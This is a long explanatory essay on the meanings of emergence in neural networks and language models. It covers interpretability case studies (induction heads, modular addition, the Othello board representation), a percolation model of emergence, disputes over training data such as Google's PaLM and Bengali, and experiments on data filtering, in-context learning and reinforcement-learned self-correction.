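He also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10^−10 can affect a network as much as choosing all the starting weights again at random. This makes the final weights practically impossible to predict, but it is weaker evidence that the network's abilities are unpredictable. The paths of molecules in a gas are also extremely sensitive to small changes, yet the gas's pressure is stable. Training loss usually varies little between random starts, though experiments with hundreds of seeds have shown that success on particular tasks can vary a good deal. Coarse variables may still exist when the details are unpredictable, and that unpredictability is a reason to look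 for them.

Havlík's criterion has little to do with size, so small networks seem to qualify as emergent too. If every trained network is emergent, the term doesn't distinguish large networks from small ones. The strength of this objection depends on how emergence is defined.

The broadest definition of emergence is too general to be interesting. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls a property nominally emergent if wholes can have it and their parts cannot. A circle has a shape, for instance, but its points do not. A network of three artificial neurons is nominally emergent because it can compute "one or the other but not both", which a single standard neuron cannot. Chalmers shows how general the definition is with filing cabinets and decks of cards, which also meet it.

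Weak emergence excludes networks whose trained weights can be found without simulating the training, whatever their size. A formula gives the best weights for fitting a straight line to data, but there is generally no such formula for a network with even a few nonlinear neurons.

The new-mechanism sense excludes more. A spam filter that adds up a separate weight for each word may not qualify, because its list of weights may already be its shortest accurate description. A giant network that had memorised a table of sums would not qualify either, but a tiny one that had learned to carry digits when adding would. The objection is therefore wrong that every network is emergent in this sense, but right that a network doesn't have to be large. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible case that involved no change of scale, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

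Pocket calculators are a more awkward case because engineers designed them to have a simple high-level description, so that users could ignore the circuits. Krakauer and colleagues accept that every engineered system has such a description, but say that because someone designed or trained these systems to produce the behaviour, people rarely call them emergent. This adds a condition about a system's history to a definition that was about its structure. In a language model, a carrying procedure would be a by-product of training to predict the next token, but training would also have rewarded it.

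In a 1990 note that he later attached to his paper, Chalmers had a similar difficulty with computer programs. Neural networks seemed emergent to him, but a COBOL program did not, because the programmer had put the complexity into how its simple parts were organised. Training puts a great deal of complexity into a language model's weights, so by this test a modern model could count as emergent or not.

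### What a claim about scale has to add

Someone who claims that a simple mechanism emerged with scale has to find it in a large model and also show that the same description fails for smaller models in the family. For example, if the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already added numbers column by column, finding that procedure in the 175-billion-parameter version would not be evidence of a new mechanism.

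Even if the smaller models lack the procedure, something other than size may explain why. A larger model trained on more text may have had more worked sums in its training data, and a longer training run might produce the same procedure in a smaller network. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to vary the number of parameters, the data and the length of training separately. They would also have to repeat each run with different random seeds, in case the procedure appears at every size but only in some runs.

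The change could be gradual and still be emergence in Anderson's sense. At each model size, a researcher could measure what share of the model's answers, right and wrong, the carrying procedure predicts. If that share rose slowly from 20% to 95% over eight sizes, there would be no size at which carrying first appeared, just as there is no number of particles at which a gas first has a temperature.

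## Evidence for new mechanisms inside trained networks

To show that a network has acquired a new mechanism, researchers have to find a structure inside the network that can be described briefly, intervene on that structure to show that it causes the behaviour, and establish that it was missing earlier in training or is missing from smaller networks.

Abrupt changes in a network's output are not evidence of new mechanisms inside it. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and report a sudden change in the words it produced. They take this as evidence that the model reorganised, but they measured properties of the output, such as word length and the number of correctly spelled words, so their results support at most emergence in the sense of a sharp change.

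Better evidence comes from examining the insides of transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and usually neurons, which process each token's information separately.

### Induction heads

If "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred in a text and the latest token is "Mrs", "Dursley" is a good guess for what comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a mechanism that produces this guess in models trained at Anthropic. The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called the induction head, searches the earlier text for a token whose record matches the latest token, and makes that token more probable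 as the continuation. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so it is much shorter than a table of common word pairs.

Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" more broadly than for tasks with worked examples. They measure it as the gap between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. They followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. In every model with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (somewhat earlier in the small models), and then stayed level. A gap of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. Despite the sharp change in this score, the overall loss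 curve showed only a small bump.

In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the change but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. Many kinds of improvement could have helped with "Dursleys", but the error on "Mrs Potter" is one that an induction head would be expected to make.

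Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. One-layer models never form induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token could, from the start, carry some information about the token before it. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models, a procedure called ablation, and found that nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads.

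The evidence is weaker for larger models. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale series, which went up to 13 billion parameters. They also had only about 15 saved copies of each model, so the match in timing is less informative there. They mention another possible explanation, that models learn at this point in training to combine layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning.

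Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on an invented list in which a month and an animal were followed by 0, a colour and a fruit by 3, and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. These examples make it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but they are too few and too selective to establish how much.

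The in-context score was about the same for all models with two or more layers, including the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted every token better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. These results suggest that GPT-3's smaller versions had induction heads too. If so, the presence of such heads alone can't explain why only the largest version was good at three-digit addition.

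### Modular addition

Some networks learn their training examples perfectly and only much later begin to solve new ones, which is called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer that did this worked internally. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

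The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents a number a as an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b, and going once around the circle takes care of the modulus. The network stores the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them with school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

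sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer off by 8 would get only about 1.4.

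Nanda and colleagues tested this description by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by just 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This comes close to an effective theory of the network, since a few formulas replace thousands of weights and predict what it does.

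The researchers could then find when the mechanism had formed by calculating two losses at different points in training. The first, measured on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed, rises as the network comes to depend on them. The second, measured with only those frequencies, falls as the rotation method becomes able to do the task alone.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss, training pairs | Ordinary loss, test pairs | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies |
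|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Begins to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network memorised the training pairs in the first period, then gradually built the rotation method over the next 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary losses barely changed. Test performance jumped in the last period, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, probably caused this, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The jump did not occur without weight decay or something similar.

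Over the training steps of a network of fixed size, test accuracy changed sharply while the mechanism changed gradually. The gradual change does not imply that anyone could have forecast the jump. Calculating the two special losses requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues write that they had no way to predict the timing.

We also can't tell from a network's good performance which method it uses. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers solve modular addition with either of two algorithms, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza". For ordinary multi-digit addition, Quirke and Barez found that transformers work on the digits in parallel and use different algorithms for different positions. A network may therefore always get the sum right without adding column by column and carrying.

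### A board inside a network trained on moves

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares, where players take turns placing discs and turning over the opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with each move given as a single token such as "E3", and nothing about the board or the rules. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

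Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with a given one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all games. The model's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from another network's activations. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, and 26% of the time at the same layer of an untrained network.

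A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They conclude that, at least in certain situations, the board representation can control the output. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simpler code, in which the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Linear probes work when they are trained to classify discs this way, and adding and subtracting vectors in this code was enough to control the predicted moves accurately.

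Krakauer and colleagues still say there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the network to predict legal moves. They also cite a study that describes the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics". The first objection seems too harsh, given that two groups changed the network's moves by changing its representation of the board. The second is harder to answer, because "it tracks the board" is a short description of what the network represents, but the rules it uses to work out the board from the moves could fill a very long list. The case for a new mechanism depends on whether the description or the list of rules has to be short.

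The Othello studies provide little evidence about when the structure appears. Li and colleagues compared a trained network with an untrained one, which shows that training created the representation but not whether it appeared suddenly. As for size, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and a single attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. These models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either, but it doesn't suggest that only large models represent the board.

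### Percolation and a predicted threshold

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried to bring sharpness and mechanism into one definition. They call a capability emergent along some axis, such as data or parameters, if it meets three conditions:

1. Performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly.
2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
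3. The model acquires a structure underlying its training data that helps it learn the capability, and the improvement tracks the learning of that structure.

The second condition excludes improvements confined to one narrow task, so the jump in modular addition would not qualify on its own. The third is weaker than the standard of intervention because it requires only a correlation between structure and performance. By design, the definition applies whether or not anyone trained the model for the capability.

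They tested the definition on an invented language with a grammar, 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Sentences had to make sense, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. A small transformer learned to produce sentences, unscramble them and write sentences containing given words. It trained on new data at every step.

The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to match subjects and objects with suitable verbs rose from almost zero to perfect. The loss dropped at the same point, and scores on the other two tasks, including those that give partial credit, jumped shortly afterwards. The third change came at around 10,000 steps. The model's score for matching things with suitable descriptions had levelled off at about 15%, roughly what it could have achieved by remembering pairs it had seen. This score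 then abruptly began to climb, though without a jump, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, reaching 30–35%.

Lubana and colleagues explain the corner with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links form a connected whole. Here, each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins two dots if a sentence has paired them. If the model has seen that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer is tall, a path of three lines leads from "lawyer" to "walks", and the model could infer that lawyers walk. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters and most such paths don't exist. Past a threshold number of lines, a single cluster contains a sizeable share of the dots.

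For a random graph with E things and K properties, the threshold is the fraction of possible pairs

p = 1/√(E·K)

or about √(E·K) lines in total. With 90 things and 1,800 properties, as in one class of the invented language, that is about 400 out of 162,000 pairs. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to the distance from it. The theory therefore also gives a corner rather than a jump.

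Since each training step shows the model more pairs, the turning point should come later in proportion to √K, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the training needed. Experiments agreed with this for matching things with descriptions. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the turning point moved in proportion to K^1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the exponent of 1.5, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things.

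Few theories in this field predict how a turning point will move, and half of this one's prediction came true. But the researchers judged what the model had learned mostly from the sentences it wrote, so their evidence for a structure in the data is stronger than their evidence for a mechanism in the network. They also located the turning point by the amount of data seen in training. The formula includes the number of things and properties but not the size of the model, so it can't predict the size at which an ability will appear.

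### From small networks to large ones

Induction heads form suddenly during training, which is different from appearing suddenly as models get larger. Every model in the study with at least two layers formed them early in training, so a two-layer model would have been a good guide to what to expect from one with 13 billion parameters. The only size threshold was between one layer and two. The rotation method for modular addition and the Othello board both appeared in one-layer networks. These findings show that training can create new mechanisms, gradually or abruptly, but they don't by themselves support any claim about what abilities larger models will suddenly gain.

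These results also don't rule out unexpected mechanisms in larger models. Olsson and colleagues warn against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. Larger models have more attention heads and may have room to combine them in ways that small models can't.

Unpublished work by Guth and Ménard gives more direct evidence of reorganisation. In a convolutional network, they found that the peak in error that marks double descent coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of the weights, which suggests that the network had begun to encode its inputs in a new way. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a case of emergence, although they don't accept double descent in general as one. The result doesn't show what procedure the network follows after the change, and language models, which are usually transformers, may behave differently.

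Comparing mechanisms across large models is difficult partly because people have to find them first. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network, and their measures apply only to its task. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, try to detect coarse-graining without knowing the mechanism. They compare how well a learned representation predicts its own future with how well the network's individual units predict that future. In a recurrent network of 500 units, this measure fell for about ten epochs of training and then rose gradually, and the rise disappeared when they scrambled the training targets. However, the measure stayed negative throughout, whereas a positive value would establish emergence. They expected negative values because the measure counts information shared by many units more than once, but as a result they can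 interpret only the trend.

Anthropic's researchers suspect that production models have no short description. Even if they are right, a model can still contain parts that can be described briefly, such as induction heads. But knowing how one part works is not enough to predict the model's answers if thousands of other parts also contribute to them.

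## Emergence as behaviour nobody trained for

When people call a behaviour emergent because nobody trained for it, they may mean that the developers did not aim for it, that the training objective did not directly reward it, or that the training data contained no examples of it.

### Aims, rewards and data

Whether developers intended a behaviour is a separate question from whether the training data contained examples of it. Suppose a company trains a model on web text to help people write letters, and customers discover that it can convert recipes from cups to grams. The company did not intend this, but many recipes on the web give both units, so training rewarded the model for predicting the right number of grams. Suppose instead that a developer wants a model to translate between two languages but has only separate texts in each. If the model learns to translate anyway, it does what the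 developer intended without having seen an example of translation.

CSET uses this sense of emergence most broadly. It counts every ability a neural network acquires as emergent, including the knowledge that the verb "bring" needs an object, because developers design only the network's structure and training algorithm. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a similar usage, in which the word covers everything that develops implicitly while a model learns to predict the next token. This accurately describes how people make language models, but it doesn't distinguish surprising abilities from dull ones.

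### What next-token prediction rewards

In older kinds of machine learning, the objective usually specifies the behaviour. Programmers who build a translation system, for example, train it on sentences paired with their translations and penalise it for errors. A language model's objective specifies no task, so it can seem that training never rewarded translation or arithmetic.

But training rewards whatever lowers the loss on the text. If a web page gives a sentence in English and then in French, a model that can translate will predict the French better. If the French sentence has ten tokens and being able to translate raises the probability of each from 0.01 to 0.5, the model's total loss on that sentence falls from about 46 to 7. On that page, training rewards translation much as it would in a system built to translate.

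Training can also reward a model for tracking information that its training data doesn't state. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves. The lists didn't include the positions of the discs, but keeping track of the board helped the network predict legal moves. Anyone who claims that training did not reward a behaviour would have to show that the behaviour doesn't help predict any of the training text, even indirectly. For a large model, that text runs to hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

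The size of the reward matters too. If only a few pages contain translations, learning to translate lowers the average loss very little, and a small model may lower it more by using its limited capacity on something more common. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Gu and colleagues explain their results on invented biographies this way. A model's capacity goes to whichever part of the data lowers the loss most, they argue, so a larger model can suddenly start learning facts that were in the data all along. An ability may therefore be absent in small models and present in large ones even though training rewarded it in both.

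### The training-data objection

Rogers and Luccioni object to the untrained-for sense because people rarely know what was in the data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Not explicitly trained for" can mean that the model saw no training data for the property, or that it did see such data but the developers were unaware of it.
2. If the developers' ignorance is enough, calling a property emergent tells us about the developers and not about the model.
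3. If the data has to be absent, someone must show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's outputs.
4. Nobody has shown this for any property.
5. So there is no evidence that any property is emergent in the sense that requires the data to be absent.

Rogers and Luccioni illustrate the second premise with chess. ChatGPT can produce chess moves that look plausible but are often illegal. The web contains a vast number of published games, so a chatbot's ability to play chess at all is less surprising than it might seem. They remark that if such cases count as emergent, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

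The fourth premise needs the most support. Companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Even when the data was public, researchers in 2024 had no established method for relating a particular output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text. They could look for exact matches, but a model can also learn from a paraphrase or from a similar problem with different numbers.

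Writing new test questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding by Lewis and colleagues that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. Those sets are tiny compared with the text used to train a language model. Some training data may also not be on the public web. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default train on data people sent to its models through its API, including researchers' trickiest test cases.

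The argument justifies asking for evidence, but it doesn't show that models copy everything they do from close matches. It also implies that the developers' ignorance is uninteresting, though a company about to release a model has good reason to care about abilities it doesn't know about, wherever they came from.

The phrase "training data for that property" is unclear. The published games are data for chess in general, but it is harder to say whether they are data for finding a legal move in a position nobody has reached. The same question arises for the Othello network, which was trained on many Othello games but not on the ones used to test it.

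### PaLM and Bengali

These distinctions were central to a public dispute about Google's PaLM. In 2022 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demonstrated the model answering questions in Bengali. He told the audience that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", according to BuzzFeed News, and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate or answer questions.

The following year, the *60 Minutes* report on AI systems "teaching themselves" skills went further. Its correspondent said that the model had not been trained to know Bengali but had adapted to it on its own. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said on the programme that after very little prompting the model could translate "all of Bengali".

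Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That small share still came to roughly 194 million tokens, according to The Daily Beast. Prompting the model in Bengali brought out what it had already learned. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it.

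A Google spokesman told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and that PaLM had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own". The programme's claim about the training data was false, but Google was defending a claim about its aims and a weaker one about what the training rewarded.

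Pichai's remark about parallel sentences was a more specific claim about the data. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) made it possible to check in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They used software to label the language of each word in PaLM's training text and pick out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. A second program turned the sentences in those passages into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and paired sentences whose numbers were close. The search found more than 30 million translated pairs, including 43,046 in Bengali and English.

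These counts contain errors. The researchers checked only 100 mixed passages by hand, all in English and French, and warn that their tools may fail in unexpected ways on languages with less text. But Pichai could be right only if all 43,046 Bengali pairs were mistakes. Two of the pairs came with the label "Bengali:", which researchers often use to mark the language when they prompt a model to translate.

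Nobody had to add these translations deliberately. Across the 44 languages, the number of passages containing translations had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of ordinary text in the language. A developer who collects more Bengali text from the web will generally collect more translations with it.

### Removing the translations

Finding translations in the training data does not show that the model needed them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data with and without the passages in which they had found translations. These passages made up 0.5% of the training examples, and the researchers replaced them with other passages that mixed languages, so the total amount of data stayed the same.

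The table shows the average quality of translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. The metric is BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Score with translations in the data | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
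| 8 billion | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Without examples in the prompt, the smaller model's score fell by 59% and the larger one's by less than 8%. The translations were therefore one cause of the ability, but the larger model could learn most of it from other text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained almost entirely on English still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt. Briakou and colleagues suggest this was because some foreign text had got through their filter and because related languages share many words and letters with English. The model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

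The experiment doesn't show how PaLM learned Bengali, because PaLM is far larger than either of these models and nobody retrained it without the translations. The 1-billion-parameter model could barely translate Bengali under any condition, so removing the translations could not make it much worse. If the trend from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters continued, PaLM would have depended even less on ready-made translations, and the spokesman's claim that it put the skill together from other material would be partly right. But the trend is based on only two model sizes, and the researchers think they trained the larger model too briefly.

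Searching the data also improved the prompts. When the researchers asked the full PaLM to translate out of English without examples, it often answered in the wrong language. Labelling each language by its own name, as many web pages do ("Français:" instead of "French:"), raised the share of answers in the right language from 69% to 97%. Including five worked examples in the prompt had the same effect, and with those examples the choice of label made no difference. The model could translate better than the original test suggested.

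### Facts and skills

As models grow, translation may depend less on matching text in the training data, but recalling facts seems to depend on it more. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Wang and colleagues studied this in the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They collected pairs of phrases that tend to occur in a task's questions and answers, counted how often each pair occurred together in the training text, and measured how closely these counts matched the probabilities the models gave their outputs.

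On TriviaQA's factual questions, the match grew closer as models got larger, reaching a correlation above 0.35 in the largest. It weakened on translation and school maths problems. The researchers also estimated how much particular training documents influenced the models' answers. Documents containing the phrase pairs had the most influence on trivia answers and almost none on translations.

A correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a larger model could write more unusual phrases without translating any better. Still, this result and the removal experiment both suggest that a larger model relies less on close matches when it translates.

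In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep a model from learning facts about hazardous biology by removing related text from its training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which was 8–9% of all documents.

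The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

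Fine-tuning helps show whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge or merely failed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. The suppression broke down quickly, even when they fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopedia articles, so these models had evidently kept the knowledge. The filtered models did not gain it from the same articles, and they remained resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology.

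The filtered models could still use new information. They answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. They needed certain training documents to know particular facts, but not to read a passage and draw an answer from it.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model will fill in missing facts by itself, at least at this size. It doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered, because the filter was designed to remove too much. It also can't show whether a far larger model could work out the missing knowledge from general biology.

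### Data that teaches in-context learning

In-context learning is a harder case because no training document has to state it. The Stanford report of 2021 called it emergent because nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for it. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposedly emergent abilities of 18 language models mostly to in-context learning. If they are right, explaining where in-context learning comes from would largely explain those other abilities too.

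Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the statistics of the data. Words in ordinary text are "bursty", so a rare name may be missing from thousands of pages and then occur ten times on one. Ordinary text also contains very many rare words, and a word's meaning can change with context. The researchers built artificial data in which they could vary each property.

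The experiment used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its number, and then a final character whose number the network had to predict. In the basic version, a character kept the same number throughout training, so the network could memorise the numbers. In bursty sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could also copy the number from there.

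To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the trained network two characters it had never seen, numbered 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each. They then asked for the number of another example of one of the characters. A network that had only memorised its training data would do no better than 50%, because the numbering was given only in the sequence.

Whether transformers learned in context depended on the training data. In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600. It also improved when each character had several possible numbers and when the handwriting was more varied, which made memorising harder. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn in context from the same data, even with as many parameters.

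In most of these experiments, networks that became good at using the sequence became bad at recalling memorised numbers, and the reverse. Large language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one network by making some characters much more common than others, with

frequency ∝ 1/rank^a

where the commonest character has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. With a = 1, the second character is half as common as the first and the tenth a tenth as common. This was the best value for combining the two abilities, and it is also close to the distribution of words in many languages.

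The training in this experiment rewarded in-context learning, because copying a number from earlier in a bursty sequence lowered the loss, but the data never included the characters used in the test. Rogers and Luccioni instead emphasise how similar the training sequences were to the test, and take the study to suggest that in-context learning appears only in transformers trained on such sequences. Both descriptions of the experiment are accurate, so whether the ability was "untrained-for" depends on how similar the training data has to be to the test before it counts as data for the ability.

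The networks in this study were small and learned from images, so the results make an explanation of in-context learning in language models plausible but don't prove it. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, would be one way for a network to use bursty text.

A model can also lose in-context learning when its data changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. The model lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps when trained on only the new language, but kept more than 94% of it when 20% English was mixed in. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well.

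The sudden change of data had damaged the model's existing ability to learn in context. English text was not necessary to prevent this. Averaging the model's parameters over time, to keep them from changing too fast, also protected downstream performance.

### Reasoning rewarded only by its results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and an algorithm makes the attempts that earn a reward more probable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way from a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format, but not any particular way of reasoning. During training, the model began to stop in the middle of a solution and reconsider its approach. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment".

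DeepSeek did not tell the model to check its work, but the reward could still favour checking. Suppose a base model reconsiders its first approach in 5% of attempts, and is right 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. Attempts in which it reconsiders get more reward on average, so training makes reconsidering more common. The same would happen with any behaviour that leads to right answers.

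Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning created the model's habit of noticing a mistake and starting again, or only made it more frequent. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek's base model already did this before any reinforcement learning. This is not surprising, since people on the web often correct themselves partway through a written solution. The finding is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning created the "aha moment".

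Finding self-correction in a base model is weak evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing. This kind of training can only reward what a model sometimes does, so some version of the habit had to exist beforehand. But a long solution may need several well-placed corrections. If a base model makes each of four necessary corrections 5% of the time, independently, it will make all four about once in 160,000 attempts. A model that makes each of them 90% of the time will succeed in about two attempts out of three. The base model would almost never solve the problem, even though it sometimes makes each of the corrections needed.

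### Known parts, new combinations

The same reasoning best answers the training-data objection, because the data may contain every part of a skill without containing the combination. Arora and Goyal develop this idea in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They treat each piece of text as drawing on several basic skills at once. As the loss falls, they argue, a model must become competent at combinations of skills, including some that the training data was too small to cover. Their derivation assumes that texts combine skills more or less at random, which is a considerable simplification.

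A rough count shows why most combinations of skills must be missing from the training data. If there are 1,000 basic skills, five of them can be chosen in about 8.3 trillion ways. PaLM's training data had 780 billion tokens, so even if every token had illustrated a different combination, the data would have covered less than a tenth of them. A model that can handle most sets of five must have learned something more general than a list of examples.

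GPT-3's addition scores are a small example of the same point. The model had probably seen many sums in training, but hardly any of the test sums, at least in the forms that Brown and colleagues searched for.

The reply only partly answers the objection. A model might handle a new combination because it resembles an old one, and many of the trillions of combinations must be nearly alike. The disagreement is then about how closely training data must match an ability to count as training for it. Almost every sentence a model writes is emergent if only an exact match counts, while nothing is emergent if any relevant ingredient counts, since a model that has learned from text must have found the ingredients there. A useful claim lies between these extremes and includes what the data lacked, for example that the model translates between Bengali and English although its training text contained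 no translated sentences in those languages.

### Tests of the claim about data

Researchers have several ways to test a claim of this kind:

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text | That relevant examples were present, and how many | Finding none does not rule out paraphrases or indirect evidence |
| Remove the examples and retrain | That the examples helped to cause the ability | Costs a new training run, and filters remove too little or too much |
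| Estimate the influence of each document | Which documents probably affected an answer | Gives an approximation, which only retraining can confirm |
| Test combinations that the data lacked | That the model goes beyond the examples it saw | Requires a decision about which combinations are new |

Searching the training data is usually the easiest first step, and it can refute a claim outright, as it almost certainly did with Pichai's. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because they don't have access to the data. Developers can search their own data, so a company that announces an untaught ability could also publish what it looked for and what it found.

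Removing training data gives the most direct evidence of cause, provided that researchers also check what else they changed. Elhady and colleagues might have misread their result if they had not tried to protect the model trained without English. The test of an ability can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false biology and expected them to do worse on the questions, but the filtered models often did better. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess.

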